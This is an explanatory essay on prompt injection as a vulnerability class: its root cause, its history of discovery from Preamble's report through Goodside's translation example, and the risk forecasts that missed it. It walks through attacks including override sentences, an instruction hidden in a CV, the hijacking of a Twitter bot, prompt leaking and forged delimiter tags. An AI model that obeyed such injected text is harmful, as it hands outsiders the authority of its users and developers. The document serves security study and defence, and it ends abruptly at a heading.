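# How to foresee new classes of AI vulnerability when capabilities change

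## What prompt injection is and what counts as a new vulnerability class

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that reads text and generates more of it. The software's developer tells the model what to do in ordinary language. If an outsider can get their own text into what the model reads, the model may follow it as though the developer or the user had written it. The attack takes little technical skill. It became practical once models could follow plain-language instructions, but nobody described it publicly until some time later. The new ability to follow such instructions was a capability shift, meaning a change in what an AI system can do. Prompt injection is therefore a test case for whether researchers can work out which attacks a capability shift allows before somebody stumbles on them.

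### How a model receives text

A language model takes in tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page the software has fetched and the model's own earlier output all go into one sequence of tokens, and the model generates a likely continuation. Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, that this removes any difference between instructions and user input. Putting quotation marks or other delimiters around the untrusted part does not help much, because they also become tokens in the same sequence.

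Developers of current models add role tags, special markers that label stretches of the sequence as system instructions, user text or tool output. They then train the model to give each stretch the authority of its role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have this effect. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn, and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) to tell which tag surrounded the text. Because the words were the same in all five cases, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations.

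The experimenters then ran the probe over a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The style of the text determined how it registered, and the tags made almost no difference. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct tags in place and 83% with every tag removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the figure was again 85%, and the probability that the same text was the user's was only 2%.

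The gardening example is only one chat, but Ye and colleagues found the same tendency in other models. They also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes several steps towards a goal.) The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most.

### What instruction tuning changed

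Language models took their input as a single sequence of tokens before prompt injection appeared. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, worked this way, but it was trained to predict the next token of text, much of it from the web. A command in the middle of its input was just more text to continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

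Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to carry out tasks stated in plain language. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten phrasings for each. They tested it on kinds of task left out of the training, and it beat the larger, untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. To check that the gain came from the instructions and not merely from practice on many tasks, they also trained versions on bare inputs and outputs or with only a dataset's name in front. Those versions did substantially worse.

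One of their sample instructions asks for a French translation and gives the sentence to translate on the same line. In hindsight, the prompt injection problem is visible in this format, because only punctuation separates the command from the text to be translated.

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, went further with GPT-3 itself. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers trained the model towards the answers the contractors preferred, without changing its architecture. At the largest size, the contractors chose the tuned model's answers over the original's about 85% of the time. The tuned model also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its tuning data contained very few of either. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to follow instructions in general.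 Customers wanted that, but a general readiness to follow instructions includes no rule about who may give them, and an instruction in a stranger's email has the same form as one from the developer.

The shared channel for commands and material was already a weakness before instruction tuning. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) showed that an outsider could also hijack a model that learned its task only from a few examples in the prompt, by supplying examples of a different task. Instruction tuning let anyone who can write a sentence exploit this weakness, and it made the models useful enough for developers to build products on them.

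### The translation example

Riley Goodside published the best-known demonstration in September 2022, though he was not the first to find the weakness. Willison reproduced it the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

A one-line prompt told GPT-3 to translate the following text from English to French. As the text to translate, Goodside entered a sentence that told the model to ignore the directions above it and give a certain joke phrase as the translation. GPT-3 returned the joke phrase, when it should have translated Goodside's sentence into French. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that the model must translate it regardless. GPT-3 returned the joke phrase again.

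GPT-3 could not tell the developer's text from the user's because nothing in the prompt recorded who wrote which part. Developers built each prompt as a single string, with their own text first and whatever the user had typed after it. The model had only wording and position to go on, and the user chose the wording of the second part. The added warning was more text of the same kind, so it could make an attack less likely to succeed but could not rule it out.

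Selvi's tests show that an injection's success depended on its wording. He tried six versions of the inserted sentence on the same translation task. GPT-3 followed four of them instead of translating them, and translated the other two into French. A system that reliably separated commands from the text it was given to translate would have treated all six the same way.

Putting the untrusted text in a separate field did not prevent prompt injection either. OpenAI already offered an editing model that accepted the instruction and the input as separate fields, and Willison noted that text in the input field could still take over the model.

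### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Goodside typed his sentence straight into the prompt, so his example is a direct injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets the application's user through content that the system fetches, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository, and never touches the application itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term.

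David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate could write to only one document, but through it they now exercise the recruiter's authority to choose whom to interview.

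The same thing can happen without an attacker. In 2024 somebody built a demo chatbot that looked up answers in the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the search had pulled into its prompt a sample command that told a model to pretend to be one. Willison called this an accidental indirect injection.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, such as by getting it to give dangerous information it would normally refuse to give. It doesn't involve an outsider hijacking someone else's system. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap because developers often write their safety rules into the prompt, where an injection can override them.

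Two widely used lists of AI attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. The grouping makes some sense because both attacks work through crafted input, but it causes problems for defence. A filter trained to detect requests for dangerous information will miss an email that asks an assistant to forward last month's sales figures, because the request is harmless in itself and the problem is who made it.

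### What makes a vulnerability class

A vulnerability class is a family of weaknesses that share one root cause. Security researchers distinguish the class from the individual flaws in it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs the standard catalogues, keeps one list of weaknesses (CWE) and another of vulnerabilities in particular products (CVE). According to MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, tracing a flaw to its root cause helps developers remove whole classes of vulnerability, whereas a patch removes a single flaw.

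Prompt injection entered MITRE's list of weaknesses in November 2024. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the root cause is that a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish that data from the developer's directives. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303 as one flaw in this class. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker, from the software development platform GitLab. GitLab fixed the flaw in later versions, but the fix did not protect other products. By August 2026, GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities in the class, including one in an Amazon toolkit for building agents.

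A delivery route is the way hostile text reaches the model. Greshake and colleagues listed several: public pages that a search will retrieve, emails, passages that a user copies and pastes, and images. A new route widens the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can supply input to a system or influence it. The root cause doesn't change, because text in an image takes over a model for the same reason as text on a page.

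The consequences of prompt injection depend entirely on what the developer has connected to the model, as MITRE notes, and range from an offensive reply to the attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The same consequence can also have different causes. Private data can leak through an injected prompt or a stolen password, so a list of harms does not identify the vulnerability classes behind them.

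It is debatable whether direct and indirect prompt injection belong to the same class. MITRE cautions that indirect injection may have a different root cause, which is that the developer wrongly trusted a third-party source. Greshake and colleagues trace it to the blurred line between data and instructions, a cause it shares with direct injection. The probe experiments favour their account, because if a model judges the source of a text by its style, how the text arrived matters little.

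MITRE files prompt injection as a child of command injection, a much older family in which outside input ends up as part of a command. That looks reasonable, but it could obscure what is new about prompt injection. MITRE's own *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (2009) warns that people can miss innovations because they misdiagnose them as a common issue. One way to check whether a class is new is to see whether the remedy for the old problem works on it.

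### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

SQL injection is the best-known of the older injection attacks. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A vulnerable program takes a value from outside, such as a name typed into a web form, and inserts it into a command without checking it properly. If the value contains SQL, the database executes it, and the attacker may be able to read or delete everything in the database. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because the two attacks are similar.

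The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it and supplies the outside value separately. The database treats that value as data and never as a command, whatever characters it contains. Databases can guarantee this because the way they operate keeps commands and data separate. Attacks peaked around 2010, by David C's account, and are now rare on websites.

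In September 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current architecture. David C explains that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model, "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking the data for it, tries to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. These measures lower the rate of successful attacks, some of them by a good deal, but they do not give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that others can trick into misusing its authority, and limit what it is authorised to do.

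In its entry for prompt injection, MITRE rates the old remedy of cleaning user input as highly effective. That is fair for a narrow format, such as MITRE's own example of a program that should accept only catalogue numbers. But an assistant that summarises email has to accept any sentence, and there are endless ways to phrase an instruction. The comparison with SQL injection therefore helps explain prompt injection but misleads about how to fix it, which is a good reason to count prompt injection as a new class.

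Prompt injection remains unsolved. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that models still have no reliable way to enforce boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Ye and colleagues likewise conclude that current defences depend on memorised attack patterns and do not fix the underlying failure.

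### Four later capabilities

Since 2022, developers have added four capabilities that change what an injected instruction can do. Tool use lets a model call other software, such as a search engine or an email client, so text in its input can cause an action. Browser and computer control lets it click and type in the same interfaces people use, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. Memory carries information from one session to the next, which can include hostile text. Communication between agents turns one model's output into another's input, so an injected instruction can spread between them.

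## How long prompt injection went undiscovered

A discovery gap is the time between a capability becoming available and the first description of the attack it makes possible. For prompt injection, the gap ranges from about three months to more than two years, depending on which events mark its start and end. There are several reasonable choices for each, because OpenAI released its instruction-following models in stages and the first people to report the weakness did so privately.

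### When the capability became available

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened access to it that year through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model. By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

The original GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so developers had to word prompts carefully to get it to do tasks. OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned model series, on the API in January 2021. Few people could use it at first. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* describes a pilot with "select customers" that year.

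Researchers elsewhere were working on the same idea. Wei and colleagues at Google described their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, in September 2021, and another group described a similar model, T0, in October. Outsiders could download T0 but not FLAN.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist for its API (OpenAI, 2021), so any developer in a supported country could sign up and try the models tuned to follow instructions. On 27 January 2022 the company made these models the default, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

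### Preamble's private report

The earliest known report came from Preamble, a small AI security company. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces an email that Preamble sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, describing how inserted text could take over a classification task, in which the model sorts items under labels. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble followed up on 4 and 19 May. The company kept the exchange private until 22 September, by which time the attack was already in the news.

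Preamble claims on this basis to have discovered prompt injection. It has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells protection for AI systems and filed for patents on ways to mitigate the attack. But in a paper submitted on 5 September 2022, a week before the attack became widely known, its researchers mention having reported the vulnerability to OpenAI. That makes it hard to argue that the company invented the report afterwards, though the paper doesn't give the report's date. Someone else may have noticed the same behaviour earlier and never written about it.

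*Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) is the first public description of prompt injection in this record. The researchers wrote 40 classification prompts, recorded each model's answer, then added a sentence telling the model to give a different label and compared the two answers. In the paper's GPT-3 example, the model gave the attacker's label a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the correct one.

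Branch and colleagues had found the attack, but they treated the inserted sentence as an adversarial example, a small change to an input that makes a model misclassify it. They spent much of the paper on whether text-similarity scores would reveal the change. They also described the GPT-3 version they tested as a model without fine-tuning, although OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions.

The paper also reports results of the same test on BERT and two related models, which fill in missing words and were never trained to follow instructions. The success rate was 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for each of the others. Those models were probably reacting to the new words nearby rather than obeying an instruction. A reader of the paper would have learned that GPT-3 had a security flaw, but not that the flaw came from instruction following or that it would affect any application built the same way.

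### September to November 2022

Goodside's translation examples made the attack famous a week later. Goodside posted them on 11 or 12 September. Willison wrote on 12 September that they had been posted "yesterday", but the tweet preserved in the AI Incident Database is dated 12 September. A difference in time zones probably explains this.

Willison's post gave the attack its name. Preamble had already called it "command injection" in a patent application that the public had not seen.

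The first well-known attack on a live product came three days after Willison's post. Remoteli.io, a remote job site, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to people who mentioned remote work. Anyone on Twitter could add text to the model's input, and the bot would publish the output from the company's account. Users made it post absurd and embarrassing statements. Hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

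On 17 November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which systematically measured the attack on GPT-3. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which attackers make the model output text they chose, from prompt leaking, in which the model reveals the developer's hidden instructions.

### The gap from each starting point

The table shows the time from each of six possible starting points to each of three possible endpoints. The figures are approximate for starting points dated only to the month.

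| Capability becomes available | To Preamble's private report (3 May 2022) | To the first public paper (5 September 2022) | To the name (12 September 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 published (May 2020) | 23 months | 27 months | 27 months |
| Instruction-tuned models in limited beta (January 2021) | 16 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| FLAN published (September 2021) | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months |
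| T0 published (October 2021) | 7 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| OpenAI removes its waitlist (18 November 2021) | 166 days | 291 days | 298 days |
| Instruction-tuned models become the default (27 January 2022) | 96 days | 221 days | 228 days |

Where the gap ends depends on what it is meant to measure. Preamble's private email to OpenAI shows how soon somebody found the flaw, but developers could not protect themselves against something they hadn't heard of. For them, the gap ended in September, 125 days after OpenAI received the email.

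The starting point is harder to choose because it depends on what caused the vulnerability. If any large language model that takes commands and data in one sequence is vulnerable, the gap starts with GPT-3. If the attack needs a model that follows instructions well, the gap starts with the instruction-tuned models.

### What the GPT-3 experiments say about the cause

*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) reports experiments that a group at New York University ran in 2022. The group tried 1,260 variations of the two attacks, built from 35 developer prompts for tasks such as grammar correction and summarising. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 and three models from other families.

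The paper's headline results are that the attacks succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-3 models, and that larger models were more vulnerable than both smaller ones and the older GPT-2. The detailed figures support only part of this. The 31% is the goal-hijacking rate for Babbage alone, the second smallest of the four GPT-3 models. The rates were 26% for Ada (the smallest), 18% for Curie and 24% for Davinci (the largest). So vulnerability did not rise with size within the GPT-3 family, and the paper's statement that Davinci appeared four times as vulnerable as Ada does not match its own table. Prompt leaking almost never worked on any of the models.

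Goal hijacking succeeded on GPT-2 only 8% of the time. Sandoval and colleagues observed that GPT-2 would write something related to the inserted instruction but would not carry it out. They argue that a model has to be able to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can hijack it this way. A model that could only translate English into French, for example, would translate an attacker's command instead of following it.

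Perez and Ribeiro's measurements fit that argument better. Goal hijacking succeeded 14% of the time on the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, 30.5% on the first instruction-tuned version of Davinci, and 58.6% on the next version, text-davinci-002. They concluded that more capable models were easier to hijack, although the success rates for the two middle sizes were again out of order.

OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, doesn't fit this explanation. It had no instruction tuning, yet it had the highest attack success rate in the New York experiments, at 46%. The scoring may explain some of this. The experimenters counted an attack as successful if the output was similar enough to the attacker's text, so a model that merely repeated its input could have had a high rate. But Selvi's example-based attack also suggests that the weakness didn't begin with instruction tuning.

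The New York group also tried to remove the weakness. They put tags around the user's text and trained the three smaller GPT-3 models to treat anything between the tags as data. Davinci was too expensive to retrain. In tests that used the same kinds of attack, goal hijacking fell to zero on all three retrained models. In a later review, *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (Sandoval, 2026), the lead researcher says that fine-tuning alone did not solve the problem, as had been hoped. For example, an attacker who can forge the tags can defeat the scheme.

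This evidence supports two estimates of how long prompt injection went undiscovered. The underlying weakness, which untuned GPT-3 already had in some form, went undiscovered for about 27 months. The version that anyone could exploit with a plain sentence was found about seven months after the models that allowed it came into general use.

### Whether the discovery was late

Only 96 days passed between OpenAI's change of default and Preamble's email, which is an argument against the claim, often made, that researchers should have found prompt injection sooner. Before November 2021, most developers couldn't use a model that followed instructions well, and those who could were mostly trying to make it useful. Once access was general, a small company found the flaw within a few months during ordinary testing.

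Prompt injection was arguably discovered late, since finding it took only a sentence in English and the thought that a user might not cooperate. It required no special equipment or access to the model's internals. OpenAI's early customers and its own staff had been able to try it since January 2021. Several groups published long lists of language model risks in those years.

The general principle was also old. In Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022), the security expert Bruce Schneier described prompt injection as an attack "I had not previously considered". One reader replied the same day that it resembled a Word macro, a program hidden in a document. Another, Clive Robinson, wrote that engineers had known since the late 1960s that trouble follows when a computer cannot distinguish instructions from data. These readers had hindsight, but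 they needed no new theory to recognise the problem.

Prompt injection was discovered fairly soon after instruction-following models became widely available, but slowly given how little effort it took to find. By the time anyone described the attack in public, developers had already spent two years building products that combined their own text with text from strangers. Willison told Ars Technica that he would be very surprised to find a GPT-3 bot that was not vulnerable.

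Low stakes may explain why so few people looked. Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, writes in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that prompt injection posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, because the models had no connection to outside networks, company databases or users' computers. An attacker could do little more than make a model write something offensive or mislabel an item. McHugh's concession is notable because his company's business depends on the threat. Sandoval and colleagues likewise recall that the social consequences of prompt injection seemed less immediate in 2022 than those of attacks on computer vision, where a misleading mark could make a self-driving car crash.

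McHugh's description fits most products of the time, but not all. The Remoteli.io bot could post publicly on Twitter. Willison had been experimenting with prompts that turned a person's question into a database query, and if a program runs such a query automatically, an injected instruction can reach the database. Such connections were still rare, so developers had some time between the first description of the attack and its first serious use.

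### Discovery gaps in older computing

Older vulnerability classes show how much both intervals can vary. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess can sometimes make the computer run it as code. James Anderson described this in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The first serious exploitation that the public noticed came sixteen years later, in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program, used a buffer overflow among other methods to spread to thousands of machines. The start of the gap before 1972 is hard to date because programs had been copying data into fixed blocks of memory for decades.

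SQL injection had a shorter discovery gap of roughly three years. Developers began to connect websites to databases in the mid-1990s, and the security researcher Jeff Forristal published the first well-known description of the attack in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. One of the first very damaging attacks began in September 2004, when an intruder used SQL injection to break into CardSystems Solutions, an American payment processor, and exposed tens of millions of card numbers.

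The security flaws in speculative execution took much longer to find. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, which an attacker can use to infer secrets such as passwords. Intel's mainstream processors had worked this way since 1995, but researchers published the attacks known as Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018, more than 22 years later. Several teams had found them independently at about the same time. No serious criminal attack that relied on them is publicly known.

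Prompt injection had a shorter discovery gap than SQL injection or speculative execution when measured from the general release of instruction-tuned models. Even the longest figure in the table, 27 months, is less than the three years for SQL injection. The comparison is generous to AI researchers because finding prompt injection required only typing a sentence into a text box, whereas finding Spectre required detailed knowledge of how processors work and measurements of tiny differences in timing.

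These cases also show that an early description doesn't guarantee an early defence. Software makers had 16 years' notice of buffer overflows before the Morris worm, and the flaw was still common enough for the worm to exploit.

### The honeymoon effect

A study of ordinary software gives another way to judge whether seven months is a long time. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined how long new software lasts before somebody reports its first exploitable flaw. The study matched release dates for 700 versions of 38 widely used packages, including Windows, Linux, Firefox and the Apache web server, with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008.

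Software engineers would expect the first flaw to turn up quickly. A new release has the most errors, and users report the easiest to find first. As the supplier fixes those, the remaining errors are harder to find and reports slow down. Researchers who modeled vulnerability discovery took this assumption from models of ordinary bugs.

Clark and colleagues tested it by comparing two intervals. If $p_0$ is the time from release to the first reported vulnerability and $p_1$ the time from the first to the second, the honeymoon ratio is

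$$\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

A release has a positive honeymoon when its ratio is above 1, meaning that the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the second did after it. This was true of 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. The median ratio was 1.54, and for major releases it was 1.8. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years.

Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to unfamiliarity, because attackers need time to learn a new system. In 77% of releases with a reported flaw, the first one found also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unnoticed in at least one previous release and cannot have been especially easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code, which nobody had studied before. The knowledge and tools used to find one flaw may help find the next, and the news may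 attract other attackers. Clark and colleagues offered these as possible mechanisms and left them for later work to test.

Prompt injection followed a similar pattern. The first public description came 221 days after the change of default, twice the median in the study. The 96 days to Preamble's email can't be compared with that median, because Clark and colleagues counted only public disclosures. After Goodside's examples, further findings came quickly. By the next day, Willison had shown that the attack could leak a developer's prompt, and another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, had got around a defence that Goodside had just proposed. The Twitter bot was hijacked within the week.

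Despite the resemblance, the honeymoon effect can't be used to predict new classes of vulnerability. The study measured how long people took to find another flaw in a particular release, and they usually knew what kind of flaw to look for. Clark and colleagues checked the flaws that had carried over from earlier versions and found that 92% were coding errors, such as buffer overflows and failures to validate input. A tester can search a new web browser for buffer overflows on the day of its release because Anderson and others have already described them. Prompt injection had not been described when GPT-3 was released, so nobody could search for it in the same way.

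Discovery models also depend on past discoveries, since they estimate how many flaws will follow by extending a curve fitted to the number found so far. A class that nobody has described is missing from that count, so a falling curve may mean that a product is becoming safer or only that testers have found all the flaws of the kinds they know about. Averages of discovery gaps have the same problem, because they include only classes that somebody eventually found. An average calculated in 2016 would have left out speculative execution, which had by then gone undiscovered for 21 years.

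## What the risk forecasts of 2021 and 2022 listed and missed

In 2021 and 2022, before prompt injection became public, several groups tried to foresee the risks of large language models. Their documents include a report from Stanford University, a book chapter by security researchers at Duke University, a paper on alignment from DeepMind, and OpenAI's safety review of a model that writes code. All four came close to describing prompt injection, but none did.

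### Stanford's four security risks

In August 2021 Stanford published a long report on foundation models, its term for models such as GPT-3 that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Section 4.7 covers security and privacy. Stanford revised the report in July 2022, and the revised section cites work from that year. It has four headings for risks:

- Single points of failure: a flaw in a foundation model may affect every application built on it.
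- Data poisoning: an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- Function creep and dual use: people use a model for purposes its developers did not foresee.
- Multimodal inconsistencies: an attacker exploits conflicts between the text and images that a model handles.

The Stanford researchers were right about single points of failure. Prompt injection worked on GPT-3 itself, so it threatened nearly every product built on the model. But the researchers expected shared flaws to come from poisoned training data, memorised private data or adversarial examples.

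In discussing data poisoning, the researchers noted that developers collect training text from the open web. An attacker could place hateful text about a particular person on a few pages linked from Reddit, and a model might learn from it. In one experiment they cite, changing two out of three million training examples was enough for a targeted attack. The researchers recognized that strangers write much of the text a model processes, but they applied this only to training, not to the pages an application fetches later.

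The Stanford researchers' example of a multimodal inconsistency is closer still. They imagined a self-driving car that mistakes the word "green" on a billboard for a green light. Someone with no access to the car could then change what it does by writing a word in a public place. Other researchers had already found a similar error in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

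The word on the billboard makes the car do its job badly by misleading it about its surroundings, whereas an injected instruction gives the model a different job. A reader could have foreseen the second attack from the first by asking what would happen if the billboard carried an instruction. That question reveals little about CLIP, which doesn't follow instructions, but applying it to GPT-3 leads directly to the idea of prompt injection.

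The researchers also compared foundation models to operating systems, databases and web browsers. Many applications depend on such a shared layer, which makes it a prime target, but its maker can also spend far more on security than any single application's developer could. The comparison was about where to concentrate defences and did not extend to how parameterised queries keep commands apart from data in a database. Anyone who had checked would have found that GPT-3 had no equivalent.

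A different group wrote the Stanford report's section on AI safety. They noted that people could control GPT-3 by "prompting", an ability that had barely appeared in the smaller GPT-2, and that nobody could list all the possible prompts. The security section described attackers but did not discuss prompting, and neither section covered how attackers might use it.

### Adversarial reprogramming

Under function creep, the Stanford researchers cited adversarial reprogramming, the closest earlier idea to prompt injection. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the attack. Most earlier attacks tried to make a neural network give a wrong answer, or one particular answer. Reprogramming makes the network perform a new task chosen by the attacker, without altering the network. The attacker does not need to work out the right answer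 for each input.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, express the idea in one line. If the network performs task $F$ and the attacker wants task $G$, the attacker looks for two conversions, $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$, such that

$$G \approx h_{\text{out}} \circ F \circ h_{\text{in}}$$

The formula reads from right to left. The attacker uses $h_{\text{in}}$ to convert an input for the new task into one the network accepts. The network processes this input as usual, and $h_{\text{out}}$ converts the output into an answer to the new task.

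Elsayed and colleagues experimented on image classifiers that normally sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. One new task was to count the white squares in a small picture. The researchers placed the picture, 36 pixels wide, in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide. The border around it was the "adversarial program" and stayed the same for every picture. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

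The hard part was finding a border that worked. The researchers searched for it by solving

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \left(-\log P(h(y)\mid X) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $W$ is the set of numbers that determines the border, $X$ is the combined image, $y$ is the correct count and $h(y)$ is the ImageNet label that stands for it. The first term shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the right label. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes large values in $W$ so that the border also works on new pictures. The search needed access to the network's parameters and took 60,000 to 100,000 training steps for each network.

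Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks and tested each on 100,000 pictures. The networks counted the squares correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time. With other borders, they read handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy or more. Training one network to resist adversarial examples made almost no difference to its accuracy on the digits. The researchers suggested that this defence failed because it prepares a network for small changes that cause mistakes, whereas a reprogramming border can be large and is meant to give the network a new function.

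Goodside had the same goal in his translation example, where his sentence replaced the developer's task with one of his own. By 2022 the attack took far less effort, because the attacker could describe the new task to an instruction-tuned model in English instead of searching for a border. The model also answered in ordinary text, which the attacker could read directly.

Elsayed and colleagues had left text for future research. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues took it up the same year in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a program to replace each token of the attacker's text with one from the classifier's vocabulary, depending on the tokens around it. One version of their method did not use the model's parameters and learned by trial and error, with a reward of +1 when the classifier returned the label the attacker needed and −1 when it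 did not. The attacker still had to train the replacement program, and the classifier could still only return labels from a fixed list.

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into "spies or spam bots", four years before Twitter users hijacked Remoteli.io's bot. The Stanford report discussed reprogramming in the less alarming context of function creep. Its example is that somebody could adapt CLIP for facial recognition, which CLIP's documentation rules out. The person who repurposes the model in that example also runs it, so the problem is one of acceptable use. If the researchers had asked whether an outsider could repurpose a model that someone else was running, reprogramming would have belonged among the attacks.

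### Models that take no instructions

*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Self-Supervised Learning* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) groups the problems under the three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality (keeping information from people who have no right to it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping a system usable).

| Aim | Problem | What happens |
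|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Data tracing and auditing | People try to find out whether a developer used their data for training |
| Confidentiality | Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a particular item was in the training data |
| Confidentiality | Reconstruction | An attacker recovers training examples from the model |
| Confidentiality | Attribute and property inference | An attacker infers sensitive facts about a person or about the whole training set |
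| Confidentiality | Hyperparameter stealing | An attacker discovers design choices such as the model's architecture |
| Confidentiality | Parameter stealing | An attacker copies the values the model has learned |
| Integrity | Backdoors | An attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and uses it later |
| Integrity | Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data or the training process |
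| Integrity | Evasion | An attacker alters an input to control the output |
| Availability | Resource depletion | An attacker makes the model slower or more expensive to train or run |

The chapter is about self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Jia and colleagues treat the resulting model as an encoder, which converts an input into a list of numbers representing its features. A developer can then train a small classifier on those numbers. The chapter's main language example is BERT, one of the older models that Branch and colleagues later tested.

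That is a fair description of BERT. An attacker can make an encoder like BERT produce misleading numbers, or steal information from it, but can't give it instructions, so the list doesn't include them. The chapter's later sections switch to the term "foundation model" and keep the same list, although the term also covers GPT-3.

The definition of evasion was broad enough to include prompt injection, since it covers any change to an input that gets the attacker the output they want, but the chapter's defences were for a narrower set of attacks. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to an input and picks the label the classifier gives most often across the noisy versions. It guarantees the same label only if the attacker's change stays below a certain size. This guarantee doesn't carry over to prompt injection, because an injected sentence can be any length and a chatbot's answer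 is not a label. Branch and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they treated prompt injection as an adversarial example.

The chapter also explains how to classify images without labelled examples. A developer writes a template such as "A photo of a ..." and fills the gap with the name of each category. The model compares the resulting sentences with the image. Developers built GPT-3 prompts in much the same way, but they let users fill the gap. Asking who fills the gap, and what else they could put there, would have exposed prompt injection.

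### Faults made by designers

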